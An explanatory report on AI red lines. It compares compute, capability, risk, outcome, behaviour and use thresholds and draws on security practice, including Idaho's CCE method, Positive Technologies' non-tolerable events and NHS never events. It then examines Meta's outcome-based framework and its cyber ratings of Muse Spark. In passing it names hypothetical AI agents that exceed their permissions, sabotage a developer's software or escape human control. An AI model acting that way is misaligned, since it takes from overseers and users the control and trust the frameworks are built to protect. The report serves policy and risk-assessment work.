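# AI red lines: forbidding outcomes or limiting dangerous capabilities

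## What a red line can name

A red line for artificial intelligence is a limit, set in advance, that is considered unacceptable to cross whatever the benefits. Governments, scientists and AI companies have all proposed such limits for the most capable models. Some forbid an outcome, such as an AI system contributing to an attack that kills thousands of people. Others forbid a capability, such as being able to guide a novice through building a biological weapon. An attack on that scale would be obvious to anyone, but only after it had happened. Tests can reveal a dangerous capability before anyone is harmed, although the results are visible mainly to the company that runs them.

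### Frontier safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Most of the limits that AI companies now work under are in frontier safety frameworks, published policies in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable, or "frontier", models. The first date from late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. The frameworks leave most product problems to other policies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that they are meant for harms that are severe, fast or irreversible, that have a credible path to happening, and to which the model adds something beyond existing tools. In practice, that has meant chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act or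 improve themselves without human control.

The frameworks spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where 16 companies, among them Amazon, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed voluntary commitments. Their central promise, set out in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), was to publish frameworks defining when severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", would be "deemed intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that point. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By then, four more companies had signed the commitments.

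The signatories did not agree on what an intolerable risk is, or even on the units for measuring one. Under the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies may define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place, deployment setting or "other relevant risk factors". Companies and lawmakers have used that freedom, so their limits are hard to compare.

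### Six ways to write a limit

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a February 2025 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, is the usual starting point for sorting red lines. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The brief covers three established types of threshold (compute, capability and risk) and a newer one based on outcomes. Limits on behaviour and use come from other sources.

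A **compute threshold** is set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a US executive order, since rescinded, placed requirements on companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶. A developer can calculate the number before training starts. But compute is a poor measure of danger, since better algorithms let smaller models do what only large ones could do before, and many large models are harmless. The Forum recommends compute thresholds only as a first filter.

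To set a **capability threshold**, a developer names a capability that would make a model unacceptably risky without added protections. The Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. This is the most common type in company frameworks, and the Forum defends it as a compromise because capabilities are closer to harm than compute is, and easier to measure than risk. But Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that capabilities are sources of risk and not risks in themselves, because the damage also depends on who uses the model and how well the target defends itself.

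A **risk threshold** is a maximum tolerated probability of harm of a given size. Aviation regulators can set such limits, as a probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, because they have long records of well-understood failures. AI developers have no comparable record, so although these probabilities are the closest measure of what people care about, nobody can yet estimate them reliably.

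To set an **outcome-based threshold**, a developer lists events that must not happen and describes the steps by which someone could use the model to cause each one. Testers then check whether the model would uniquely enable any of these threat scenarios. The only example the Forum cited in 2025 was Meta's framework, which Meta had announced four days earlier. This approach is attractive because many dangerous skills are also useful. Finding a flaw in software, for example, is the first step in both attacking and repairing it, and a developer who starts from the attack does not have to count the skill itself as crossing the threshold.

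Outcome thresholds remain uncommon. A year later, Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) includes a table of its members' cyber thresholds that labels five of the six companies "capability" and only Meta "outcome". The two labels can also describe nearly the same threshold. Meta's first cyber outcome is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a well-protected corporate network, while OpenAI's "High" capability threshold includes automating end-to-end operations against reasonably hardened targets.

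A **behavioural limit** forbids an act by the AI system, whoever asks for it and whether or not harm follows. The red lines that Western and Chinese scientists proposed at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in March 2024 include one such limit, that no AI system should take actions to unduly increase its own power and influence. Companies can also express a behavioural limit as a rate. xAI's framework, as METR quotes it, made release conditional on the model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

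Finally, a **limit on use** applies to what people do with a system, regardless of how capable it is. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans several uses of AI outright.

The table below expresses one worry in all six forms. The example comes from California's Senate Bill 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk includes a single incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to more than a billion dollars of damage, for instance by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The wordings are illustrations, and the probability in the last row is invented.

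| Written in | The limit | When it applies | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations needs full cyber testing | Before training, from the planned budget | Schedule the tests and report the run |
| Capability | The model can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help | When tests show the ability | Add safeguards before release, or hold the release |
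| Behaviour | The system must not attack a computer whose owner has not consented | Every time the system runs | Train it to refuse, monitor it, correct each breach |
| Use | Nobody may deploy the model for offensive cyber operations | At sale and for as long as a customer has access | Vet customers and cut off violators |
| Outcome | No attack that the model makes possible may cause a billion dollars of damage | From the first moment anyone can use or steal the model | Work through the threat scenarios and block them |
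| Risk | The yearly chance of such an attack must stay below 1 in 10,000 | Before release, and again whenever the estimate changes | Estimate the chance and reduce it, or hold the model back |

The compute row applies earliest and doesn't refer to cyberattacks. The outcome row names the harm people fear, but taken literally it requires nothing of the developer until the damage is done, which is why the Forum's definition pairs outcomes with threat scenarios. Once the developer starts testing those scenarios, its daily work is much like the work under a capability threshold. The two limits would still differ if companies everywhere improved their defences so that a break-in of this kind no longer led to a billion-dollar loss. The model would still be over the capability limit, but the outcome limit would no longer give the developer a reason to hold it back.

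The same model can also comply with one type of red line and violate another. A system that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, but that its developer offers only to vetted defenders, exceeds the limit on capability while staying within the limit on use.

### Uplift, baselines, elicitation and safeguards

The capability row describes a model acting alone. Just as often, the concern is a model that helps a person. Uplift measures this help as the increase in the person's chance of success over a stated baseline, meaning the tools and knowledge they are assumed to have without the model. Researchers can measure uplift with a controlled trial in which one group uses the model and another uses, for example, a search engine.

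Suppose 2 in 100 novices complete a task with a search engine and 6 in 100 with the model. The model triples their chances, an uplift of 4 percentage points. If the comparison group instead uses last year's freely downloadable model, and 5 in 100 succeed, the same new model's uplift is only 1 percentage point. Developers choose different baselines. According to the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 survey of frameworks, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, before safeguards, while Microsoft compared its models with those currently available, including ones that anyone can download. Under most frameworks, developers then judge whether the uplift is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that they have to decide for themselves what those words mean.

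Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. In a hacking exercise, they may give the model a command line and specialist software, or train it further for the task. A model may fail without these aids at something it could do with them. Testers have no standard method of elicitation, so it is hard to compare one developer's score with another's.

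Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model that has a dangerous capability. Some change the model itself, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Others work outside the model, such as filtering dangerous requests, monitoring users, or protecting the model's files from theft. Both kinds matter, because a thief who copies the files can run the model without the developer's filters.

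### Prohibitions and triggers

Limits differ in what happens when a model crosses them, as well as in what they name. A prohibition forbids something outright, while a trigger requires the developer to do something further, usually add safeguards. Treaties on chemical and biological weapons are prohibitions. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of AI red lines partly to these treaties, which reflect the view that some risks call for a ban, however well anyone promises to manage them. Company capability thresholds are nearly all triggers. The Frontier Model Forum describes two steps, in which a model first reaches an "enabling capability" and the developer then decides whether its safeguards make training or release acceptable.

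OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model that reaches the High threshold, and during development too for one that reaches Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required its strictest isolation for all work involving Astra, began monitoring every use of the model with tools, and paused a significant number of workloads until they met the new standard. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, though it attributed the wider slowdown partly to a recent security incident. Other training and testing of Astra continued. If the framework had prohibited Critical capabilities, OpenAI would have had to stop work on the model or remove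 those capabilities.

So a developer can cross a trigger without breaking its commitment, which is impossible with a prohibition. People often overlook this distinction when they talk about red lines. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, welcomed the Seoul thresholds as "red lines" past which development would be too dangerous "without adequate mitigation". *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for capabilities that are unacceptable regardless of mitigation, and notes that it has no universally accepted definition. The 166 experts surveyed treated the two ideas differently. On a scale from −2 to 2, their support for using red lines to decide whether to pause development averaged 0.93, compared with 0.50 for capability thresholds. They preferred to use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs more safeguards (1.21).

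Red lines usually prohibit outcomes and treat capabilities as triggers for precautions, but other combinations exist. The scientists at the International Dialogues proposed that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks causing serious financial losses, which is a prohibition on a capability. Meta's framework attaches graded precautions to outcomes, which makes it largely a system of triggers. Many triggers also include a prohibition, as in the Seoul commitments, under which developers agree to stop if no safeguard is good enough. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. How effective such a clause is depends on who decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and in a voluntary framework that is normally the developer.

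It is fairer to compare capability thresholds and forbidden outcomes by what each commitment is worth to people outside the company than to fault a threshold for not forbidding a catastrophe, or a forbidden outcome for not specifying next month's tests.

The Seoul text calls for thresholds whose breach can be assessed, but it doesn't specify who should assess it. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the most strongly supported of the 98 statements was that external actors should be able to verify thresholds.

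A developer may be able to satisfy the wording of a limit without removing the danger. The companies mostly write these limits themselves, choose the baseline and run the tests, and the same experts rank conflicts of interest second only to verification.

The commitment may not cover harms that nobody had listed when the developer wrote it. Jackson and colleagues point out that general-purpose systems can fail in new ways that are hard to list, while most frameworks are built around the same few dangers.

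## The case for forbidden outcomes in security practice

People who defend computer networks settled on forbidden outcomes after first trying to fix every vulnerability. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, began studying attacks on critical infrastructure in the late 1990s and spent years finding and closing weaknesses in energy systems. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) recounts how they came to see patching every vulnerability as impossible. Companies that break into networks for paying clients have found much the same. Positive Technologies' *Business in the crosshairs* covers 45 assessments that the Moscow security company carried out in 2020 and 2021. In 93% of the attempts from outside, its testers reached the client's internal network, on average within two days. Testers who started inside could take full control at every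 company.

If attackers are going to get in anyway, defenders have to decide what to stop them from doing next. Practitioners of the outcome approach ask an organisation's leaders to name the few events it could not survive, then concentrate money and testing on those. Executives can usually say whether a week without production would ruin them, even if they could never rank ten thousand software flaws. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020), the first part of the Idaho laboratory's manual, tells teams to look at the impact of an event and largely set aside whether anyone intends it. They therefore don't have to estimate how likely an attack is, and it is this kind of estimate that makes risk thresholds so hard to use for AI.

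### Non-tolerable events

Positive Technologies calls an event "non-tolerable" if a cyberattack could cause it and it would either keep the organisation from reaching its goals or seriously disrupt its main business. In its client guide, *Что такое недопустимые события?* ("What are non-tolerable events?"), the company leaves the choice to senior managers, since they know what would be catastrophic for the organisation as a whole.

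A working group first drafts a list of candidate outcomes, starting from the damage rather than the technology. Positive Technologies publishes a map of typical events by sector, such as fraudulent transfers from a bank's correspondent account, to help with this. Executives then rank the candidates and, where they can, set a threshold of damage. The guide's examples include a production stoppage of more than five hours, the theft of more than 15% of net profit, and the loss of a single VIP client. A leak of customers' personal data has no threshold, so presumably any leak counts.

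Department heads then work out which business processes each event would pass through, which computer systems support those processes, and what checks already exist. IT and security specialists identify the target system, where an attacker could cause the event directly, and the key systems the attacker would need to control to reach it. For the theft of company funds, the target might be the software that sends payments to the bank, and the key systems might be the finance staff's computers and the server that manages user accounts. Before any test, the specialists write down the criteria for confirming that the event is possible. Senior management then approves the finished list.

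The testers attack the client's real systems and stop one step before the event. At two out of three banks, they reached target systems with the privileges to carry out banking operations, but didn't need to move any money to show that the event was feasible. In effect, a client passes on an event if the testers cannot meet the criteria in the time it has paid for. Clients named six events on average, and testers confirmed that 71% of the events were feasible, including 87% at industrial companies and 62% at banks. The company estimated that an attacker would need no more than a month to cause one.

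These figures come from a vendor that sells both security products and assessments, and alarming results help it sell both. Clients specified in advance which systems to check in only a third of the 45 projects. If the 71% comes from those projects alone, it is based on only about 15 clients and 90 events.

Positive Technologies has also opened the test to outside researchers. Bug bounty programmes normally pay researchers for reporting flaws, but this one pays them for causing a forbidden outcome. In February 2024, according to a company press release carried by Zawya (2024), the company offered more than $650,000 to the first person who could steal money from its accounts or plant malicious code in its products. To claim the reward for planting code, a researcher had to place a malicious build on one of the company's update servers and prove with a screenshot that it was available for download.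 The rules forbade using the build, and the company said its internal controls would keep any malicious update away from customers. Researchers who got part of the way could earn $3,300 to $5,500 for gaining a foothold inside the network and $33,000 to $55,000 for inserting code into a public release at the storage or test stage.

The company had rehearsed first, in November 2023, by building a copy of part of its development systems for a hacking exercise in which participants tried and failed to insert a backdoor. In June 2026, Standoff 365, the platform that hosts the bounty, was still advertising up to 60 million roubles for demonstrating a non-tolerable event. Other Russian firms, including T-Bank and Rambler&Co, had posted their own offers.

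American AI developers could borrow this method, but US sanctions would generally prevent them from hiring the firm without a licence. The US government sanctioned the firm in April 2021. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority* (2021) accused it of supporting Russia's Federal Security Service and hosting conventions that Russian intelligence agencies use for recruiting. The company rejected these as "groundless accusations", according to Channel Futures' *Positive Technologies Calls Out 'Groundless Accusations' of Supporting Russian Spies*. As of June 2026, SpyLedger's *Positive Technologies*, a profile on a site that tracks spyware vendors, still listed the firm as under US sanctions.

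### Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering

The Idaho laboratory developed its own method, Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE), for physical systems such as power grids and pipelines. The work began in 2016 with $300,000 of internal funding, and a trial at the utility Florida Power and Light followed. By July 2025, Oberhaus reports, the laboratory had carried out more than 35 engagements with major utilities and defence installations and had licensed the method to 11 companies. The laboratory reserves what it calls Tier 1 engagements for organisations whose services are highly critical to national security, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021).

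A CCE team starts by assuming that the attacker already has network access, every password, expert knowledge of the equipment and ample resources. The team, which includes engineers and security specialists, then agrees with the organisation on how much damage is too much and which systems to examine. In one of the manual's examples, the limit is an outage in the transmission system that costs more than a million dollars to repair. The team lists events beyond that limit, drawing on past accidents, human errors and natural disasters as well as known attacks. It then removes any that nobody could cause through a computer.

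To rank what remains, the team scores each event on six criteria, with 0 for no effect, 1 for low, 3 for medium and 5 for high, and gives more weight to the criteria that matter most to the organisation. Electricity specialists chose these weights for the manual's example:

severity (%) = (3 × area + 3 × duration + 3 × breadth + 2 × integrity + 2 × safety + 1 × cost) ÷ 70 × 100

"Breadth" is how widely the attack affects equipment, and "integrity" is how much the owner could trust the system after repairing it. An event that scores 5 on everything totals 70.

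Freeman and colleagues apply the formula to an accident at a new power plant. A power interruption knocked out the control system, two oil pumps failed to start, and a steam turbine slowed to a halt without lubrication. Repairs cost $12 million and the plant lost another $30 million in income. The accident scored 5 for duration but only 1 for area, because the utility could supply its customers in other ways. It also scored 3 each for breadth, integrity and cost, and 1 for safety. The formula gave it 38 points out of 70, or 54%. If the team had set its cut-off at 60%, this $42 million loss would not have made the list of highest-scoring events. The organisation's decision-makers review that list and decide whether to commit time and money to the remaining steps.

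In the second phase, the team works backwards from the equipment that would have to fail and collects everything it can about every connected system, supplier, document and person. The manual calls the goal "perfect knowledge". An attacker would want the same information, so the team needs a plan to protect it before collecting anything. For the same reason, an organisation can't publish the evidence for its most important safety claims without helping potential attackers.

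In the third phase, the team takes the attacker's side and writes out plausible attacks on paper: how to gain access, what to do once inside, in what order, and what would trigger the attack. There may be countless routes to an event, but they tend to converge on a few choke points. In one case that Oberhaus describes, the laboratory examined how an attacker could disrupt a gas company's network badly enough to affect power plants. The team started with thousands of miles of pipeline and ended with a handful of compressor stations and digital assets that needed better security. Nobody attacks a live system in this phase, so the team doesn't have to stop a test before it causes harm.

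In the last phase, the team looks for "protections", measures that make the event impossible to cause by computer. Suppose the event is an overflowing storage tank, and a computer controls the pump that fills it. Engineers can fit a separate float switch that cuts the pump's power when the liquid rises too high. An attacker who has taken over every computer on the site still cannot use them to make the tank overflow. Where no protection is possible or practical, the team settles for "mitigations", which help the organisation detect an attack, contain it or recover from it.

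This standard is stricter than the one Positive Technologies applies. A failed break-in shows that one team didn't succeed in the time available, whereas a float switch works however skilled the attacker is. CCE's weakness is that its conclusions depend on the team's imagination and on accurate drawings of the plant. According to the manual, the scenarios are not exhaustive.

Some specialists who accept CCE's premise have also criticised it. Dale Peterson (2021), who writes about industrial control system security, considers the first step, identifying the high-consequence events, the key to the method. He expects the full method to be most useful to organisations that are new to the subject or that value its brand and documented rigour. He argues that organisations with mature security programmes would do better to go straight to reducing the consequences of an attack.

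### Tests with an outside referee

In both methods, the organisation being examined approves the list of events and decides what to do about the results. European bank supervisors have added outside oversight. Under TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published in 2018, specialists research who would plausibly attack a particular bank and how. Testers then imitate those attackers against the live systems behind the bank's critical functions. Most of the bank's defenders don't know about the test, but a small control team inside the bank does, and it can halt the test if something is about to break.

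A test manager from the supervising authority follows the exercise from the choice of targets to the final report, and the authority can refuse to recognise a test that broke the rules. The test has no pass mark. Instead, the authority certifies that the bank was properly tested, and the bank must produce a plan to fix what the testers found. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required the financial institutions that supervisors select to undergo threat-led tests of this kind, normally at least every three years.

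The referee vouches for how the bank ran the test but does not promise that an attack would fail. This is still more assurance than a company can offer by testing itself, because the referee stops the bank from quietly leaving out its payment system or ending the exercise when the testers get close. The arrangement works partly because bank supervisors already have the legal power to enter a bank, see its systems and order repairs.

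### Medical never events

Hospitals in England have worked under a public list of forbidden outcomes for years. Tees Law's *Never Events on the rise?* explains that a "never event" is a serious incident that should not occur if staff follow national safety guidance. Examples are operating on the wrong side of the body and leaving a swab inside a patient. NHS England, which oversees the health service, writes the list. Under the current version, from 2018, even one never event is a warning sign about an organisation's basic safety systems. A listed incident must be preventable as well as serious, so the list leaves out many deaths that no known precaution would reliably stop.

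Hospitals report never events to a national database. If a report doesn't match any definition on the list, the body that commissioned the care asks the hospital to add detail or withdraw the label, according to NHS England's *Never Events*. The definitions are specific enough for this to work. NHS England (2026) received 416 reports for the year to March 2026, and all but 13 appeared to fit a definition.

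That left 403 never events in a single year, with at least 27 every month. Of these, 166 were surgery or another procedure at the wrong site, 121 were objects left inside patients, and 50 were wrong implants. The figures are provisional and change. Using the data available in 2025, Tees Law reported 139 events for April to July of that year, but by April 2026 NHS England's count for the same four months had reached 149.

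England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch investigated why such events kept happening and concluded in 2021 that several of them did not belong on the list. The precautions against them relied too heavily on people remembering to do the right thing, so it was wrong to call the events wholly preventable. In February 2024, NHS England opened a consultation on whether the framework still helped improve safety, and it has been exploring a new approach since September 2025.

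The breakdown by type is at least consistent with the investigators' view. Only three patients fell from windows with missing or faulty restrictors, and only one became trapped in bed rails. A window restrictor is a physical barrier, like the float switch in the tank, whereas preventing surgery on the wrong site depends on staff making the right checks. But hospitals perform a great many operations, so we can't tell from the raw counts how much of the difference is due to the barriers.

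The never-events list is a useful but limited model for AI red lines. Outsiders can read the definitions, count the breaches and see which hospitals reported them, while most technical limits are harder to follow. Yet 403 breaches still occurred, and hospitals kept running after each one. In practice, a never event triggers an investigation. Hospitals can learn this way because each event, however bad for the patient, is small enough for the system to survive. A limit on AI-assisted pandemics should not rely on learning from breaches, because even one could do too much harm.

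### Carrying the playbook over to AI

Lisa Thee proposed in *Be a good AI ancestor* (Help Net Security, October 2026) that AI safety should follow the example of cybersecurity by defining red lines for AI, testing them and proving compliance. Thee, who previously worked at Intel and is now a commissioner at the Global Council for Responsible AI, leads the council's work on international red lines, which aims to set boundaries for autonomous AI systems and put them into practice.

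Her main precedent comes from child protection. At Intel, Thee helped lead a collaboration between technology companies, charities and police to get intelligence about abused children to the officers who could rescue them. The collaboration cut the time this took from about 30 days to about 24 hours. Thee concludes that competitors will cooperate when human safety is at stake, provided they have a shared objective, proper legal authority and measurable results.

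She argues that security teams already have much of the technical knowledge they need, such as how to restrict access, check suppliers and respond to incidents. With autonomous systems, they also need to consider whether the systems' intended capabilities could produce unacceptable outcomes. Her examples include an agent with excessive permissions that takes unauthorised actions, and a compromised connection that sets off failures across several systems.

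These examples suit the outcome method because they happen inside the organisation that uses the AI. A hospital can decide that its scheduling agent must never delete patient records, trace which accounts and databases the agent would need to do so, and let testers try to cause a deletion on a copy. The child-protection precedent is weaker evidence for the method, because police had many cases in which to measure the delay and everyone agreed on what a better result looked like. A developer trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened has no such cases.

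The proposal is hardest to apply to the companies that build the models. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes attacks on an AI model from attacks that use a model against the rest of the world. It found that existing catalogues of attack techniques dealt mostly with the first kind, and recommended extending them to the second. A developer protecting its own model is in much the same position as a bank, but when attackers use the model against others, the developer is closer to the manufacturer of a tool that a burglar might take to any bank.

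The table below sorts some illustrative events by who controls the systems involved, and therefore by how far a test could go.

| Forbidden event | Who controls the systems | How far testers could go |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the developer's most capable model | The developer | One step short of the theft, on the real systems |
| An AI agent sabotages the developer's own software | The developer | One step short on the real systems, or all the way on a copy |
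| A customer's AI agent wipes the customer's records | The customer | All the way on a copy, if the customer takes part |
| Criminals use the model to shut down hospitals across a country | Hundreds of hospitals and their suppliers | All the way on a replica, which may differ from most real hospitals |
| Terrorists use the model to start an epidemic | Laboratories, suppliers, health services and governments | Early steps only, with harmless substitutes |

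The methods of Positive Technologies and the Idaho laboratory apply almost unchanged to the first two rows. The developer would bear the loss itself, so it can judge how much loss is too much. It owns the systems, so it can give testers access and repair what they find. The step that testers leave out is small, because a thief with full access to a file can copy it.

Each of these advantages weakens further down the table. When executives at a utility set a limit of a million dollars, they are deciding how large a loss their own company can bear, and Freeman and colleagues note that the same loss can count as low for one utility and medium for a smaller one. An AI developer that sets a limit on deaths or damage is deciding for people who had no say in it. The developer also does not control the places where the harm would happen. CCE teams may leave out systems that an organisation does not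 control, such as its water supply. An AI developer that applied the same rule to misuse of its model would have to leave out nearly everything that mattered.

Replicas can make up for some of this. Positive Technologies lets hackers attempt both of its non-tolerable events on a copy of its systems, which Standoff 365's *Part of the Positive Technologies infrastructure* calls a digital twin. An AI developer could likewise build a replica of a hospital network and ask its AI to break in. But while Positive Technologies copied systems it knew intimately, the AI developer would be guessing at the defences of hospitals it had never seen, and any of them might be weaker than the replica.

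Testers have no adequate replica of an epidemic. They can check whether the model gives accurate advice, or whether novices with its help manage a harmless laboratory task. Nobody may rehearse the many steps between those results and an outbreak, including obtaining the pathogen, growing it, releasing it and escaping detection. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about how near a result is to an outbreak, whereas such disagreement rarely arises when a tester is sitting at a bank's payment terminal. Threat scenarios of the kind Meta uses have this difficulty because the developer has to infer most of the path to the outcome.

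The CCE assumption that the attacker is already inside also applies to AI. A developer can assume that criminals will get past its filters or steal the model, and then ask what they could do with it. The idea of a protection applies too, but it calls for different measures, because an AI developer cannot fit a float switch in someone else's factory. Acting alone, the developer can make an attack with its model impossible only if it builds a model that can't help with the attack or prevents anyone from getting access to the model. In both cases it would be limiting a capability or access to one, even though it started with an outcome to prevent.

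Governments and infrastructure owners could do more to prevent forbidden outcomes, since they control or regulate the systems that an attack would hit. Ee and colleagues recommended that the US cybersecurity agency assess how frontier AI affects the ten most vulnerable functions that the country depends on, and repeat the assessment at least every one to two years. Under such an arrangement, the people who run power grids and hospitals would name the events to prevent and repair the weak points, while AI developers would supply the model and the expertise to use it in test attacks.

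## Meta's framework built on catastrophic outcomes

Meta bases its commitments on outcomes more than any other frontier developer does. Version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 2026, lists eight catastrophic outcomes and twelve threat scenarios that could lead to them. Three of the outcomes involve cyberattacks or online fraud, three involve chemical or biological weapons, and two are failures of the controls that keep people in charge of AI systems. Meta was still applying this version in July 2026, and there appears to be no later one.

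The method begins much like the Idaho laboratory's. Meta names the outcomes, then works with its own specialists, and sometimes outside ones, to describe how an attacker or the AI itself could cause each one. For every scenario, the specialists list "enabling capabilities", the skills a model would need for its role in the scenario. Testers measure those skills in a version of the model without safeguards. Based on the results, two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, rate the model moderate or lower, high, or critical. If the rating calls for safeguards, engineers add them and testers try to defeat them. Meta then assesses the remaining risk, and one of the two executives decides whether to release the model.

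### What counts as a catastrophic outcome

An outcome must meet four criteria to get onto Meta's list:

- **Plausible:** Meta can trace a path to the outcome and describe at least one scenario along it that testers can simulate.
- **Catastrophic:** the harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** without general-purpose AI, nobody could now cause the outcome at that scale, with that kind of attacker or for that cost.
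- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the impact at once, or would have no feasible way to stop it.

Meta's outcomes are so specific because they must meet the "net new" criterion. Governments have made chemical weapons for more than a century, so a chemical attack in general would not qualify, but an attack by a small group with little training might. Meta's first weapons outcome is therefore the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill. The second is the spread of high-impact weapons to highly skilled groups, and the third is the development of biological weapons with new capabilities.

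These entries specify the harm and also who causes it or how, so they are not purely forbidden outcomes. The drawback is that similar damage may count under one entry, another, or none, depending on how it came about.

Meta also does not specify how large the harm must be. Its cyber outcomes refer to "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" without a figure for either. The Idaho manual's example utility set its threshold at a million dollars of repairs, and California's law uses a billion dollars of damage. Readers of Meta's framework could disagree about whether a $50 million theft is catastrophic.

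### Three risk levels

The ratings depend on whether a model "substantially contributes" to an outcome, meaning it is a material factor, or "uniquely enables" it, meaning it is an essential controlling factor. The second standard is harder to meet, and Meta relied on it more heavily in version 1.

| Rating | What Meta finds before adding safeguards | What Meta may do next |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model has relevant skills but could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Release it |
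| High | Releasing the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Release it only with tested safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce that risk | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels, and release only on the same terms as a high-rated model |

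A model can become critical before anyone outside Meta has used it, for instance if a thief could cause a catastrophe with a partly trained copy. Meta says that protecting such a model could mean restricting access so tightly that its own teams could not continue working on it.

### Cyber 2 from outcome to decision

Meta's Cyber 2 entry concerns zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed. The forbidden outcome is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software, resulting in large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

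In the threat scenario, the AI finds and exploits flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more, on average, to find, and does so with significantly less money or time than anyone would need without frontier AI. The enabling capability is the ability to reliably find and exploit flaws in large, real-world codebases.

Testing starts with "capture the flag" exercises, hacking puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text, for example by breaking into a single weakly defended machine. The model gets no hints and ten attempts at each puzzle. If it scores below 75% in every category of puzzle, Meta rates its cyberattack risk as moderate or lower and doesn't need to test it further.

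This first hurdle is deliberately easy to clear, because Meta wants an early warning. Suppose a model has a 13% chance of solving any given puzzle in one attempt, and each attempt is independent. Its chance of solving the puzzle within ten attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

A model that fails seven times out of eight can therefore still set off the next stage.

Once it does, Meta provisionally rates the model high and holds back the planned release until testers have tried harder tasks. For Cyber 2, the model must find and exploit serious flaws in real software. Meta gives an example of a result that would confirm the high rating: working code that an AI agent uses to exploit a critical flaw in a popular program. The flaw and the program count only if an attack on them could plausibly cause widespread casualties or significant financial loss.

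Meta's example leaves out the month of expert work. A model that exploited a critical flaw experts could have found in a week would meet the example, although it would not fit the scenario. In that respect, the test is more cautious than the scenario. It is also much easier to run, because nobody has to estimate how long a team of experts would have taken.

If the high rating stands, Meta commits to study whether the capability would help attackers more than defenders, and to consider giving defenders, such as major software providers, early access. Testers then repeat the evaluation with filters, usage limits and monitoring in place. Meta can release the model only if these safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

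### How Meta rated the cyber skills of its models

Meta has taken two versions of its Muse Spark model through this process, with different results. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) covers the first version, and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) covers the second.

| Test, without safeguards | Muse Spark (April) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench: 40 hacking puzzles, ten attempts each | 79.0% | 97.0% |
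| CyberGym: trigger a known flaw in real software, one attempt | 43.5% | 59.0% |
| ExploitGym: turn a known flaw into a working attack, within two hours | Not reported | 5 of 869 |
| CyScenarioBench: complete a multi-stage attack on a network, 20 attempts | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Cyber rating before safeguards | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out |

CyberGym and ExploitGym are Meta's main tests for Cyber 2, while the network attacks relate to the Cyber 1 outcome. *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the outside firm Irregular, describes similar limits in the first model, which had solid basic knowledge but completed no full attack scenario.

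The July results fall far short of Meta's definition of Cyber 2. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce flaws that people have already found and described, whereas a zero-day is unknown to the software's makers. Meta's model also succeeded on fewer than 1% of the ExploitGym tasks, which is not reliable exploitation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216 of the same tasks in two hours, according to figures Meta quotes, though the companies' test conditions differed. Meta placed its own model in the middle of the field on CyberGym and said it was adopting the high rating conservatively.

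Meta attributes the new rating to two changes between April and July, without specifying how much each one mattered. The scores rose, though the framework sets no CyberGym score at which a model becomes high-risk. Meta had also begun to sell access through an interface that lets outside developers connect the model to tools and write their own instructions for it.

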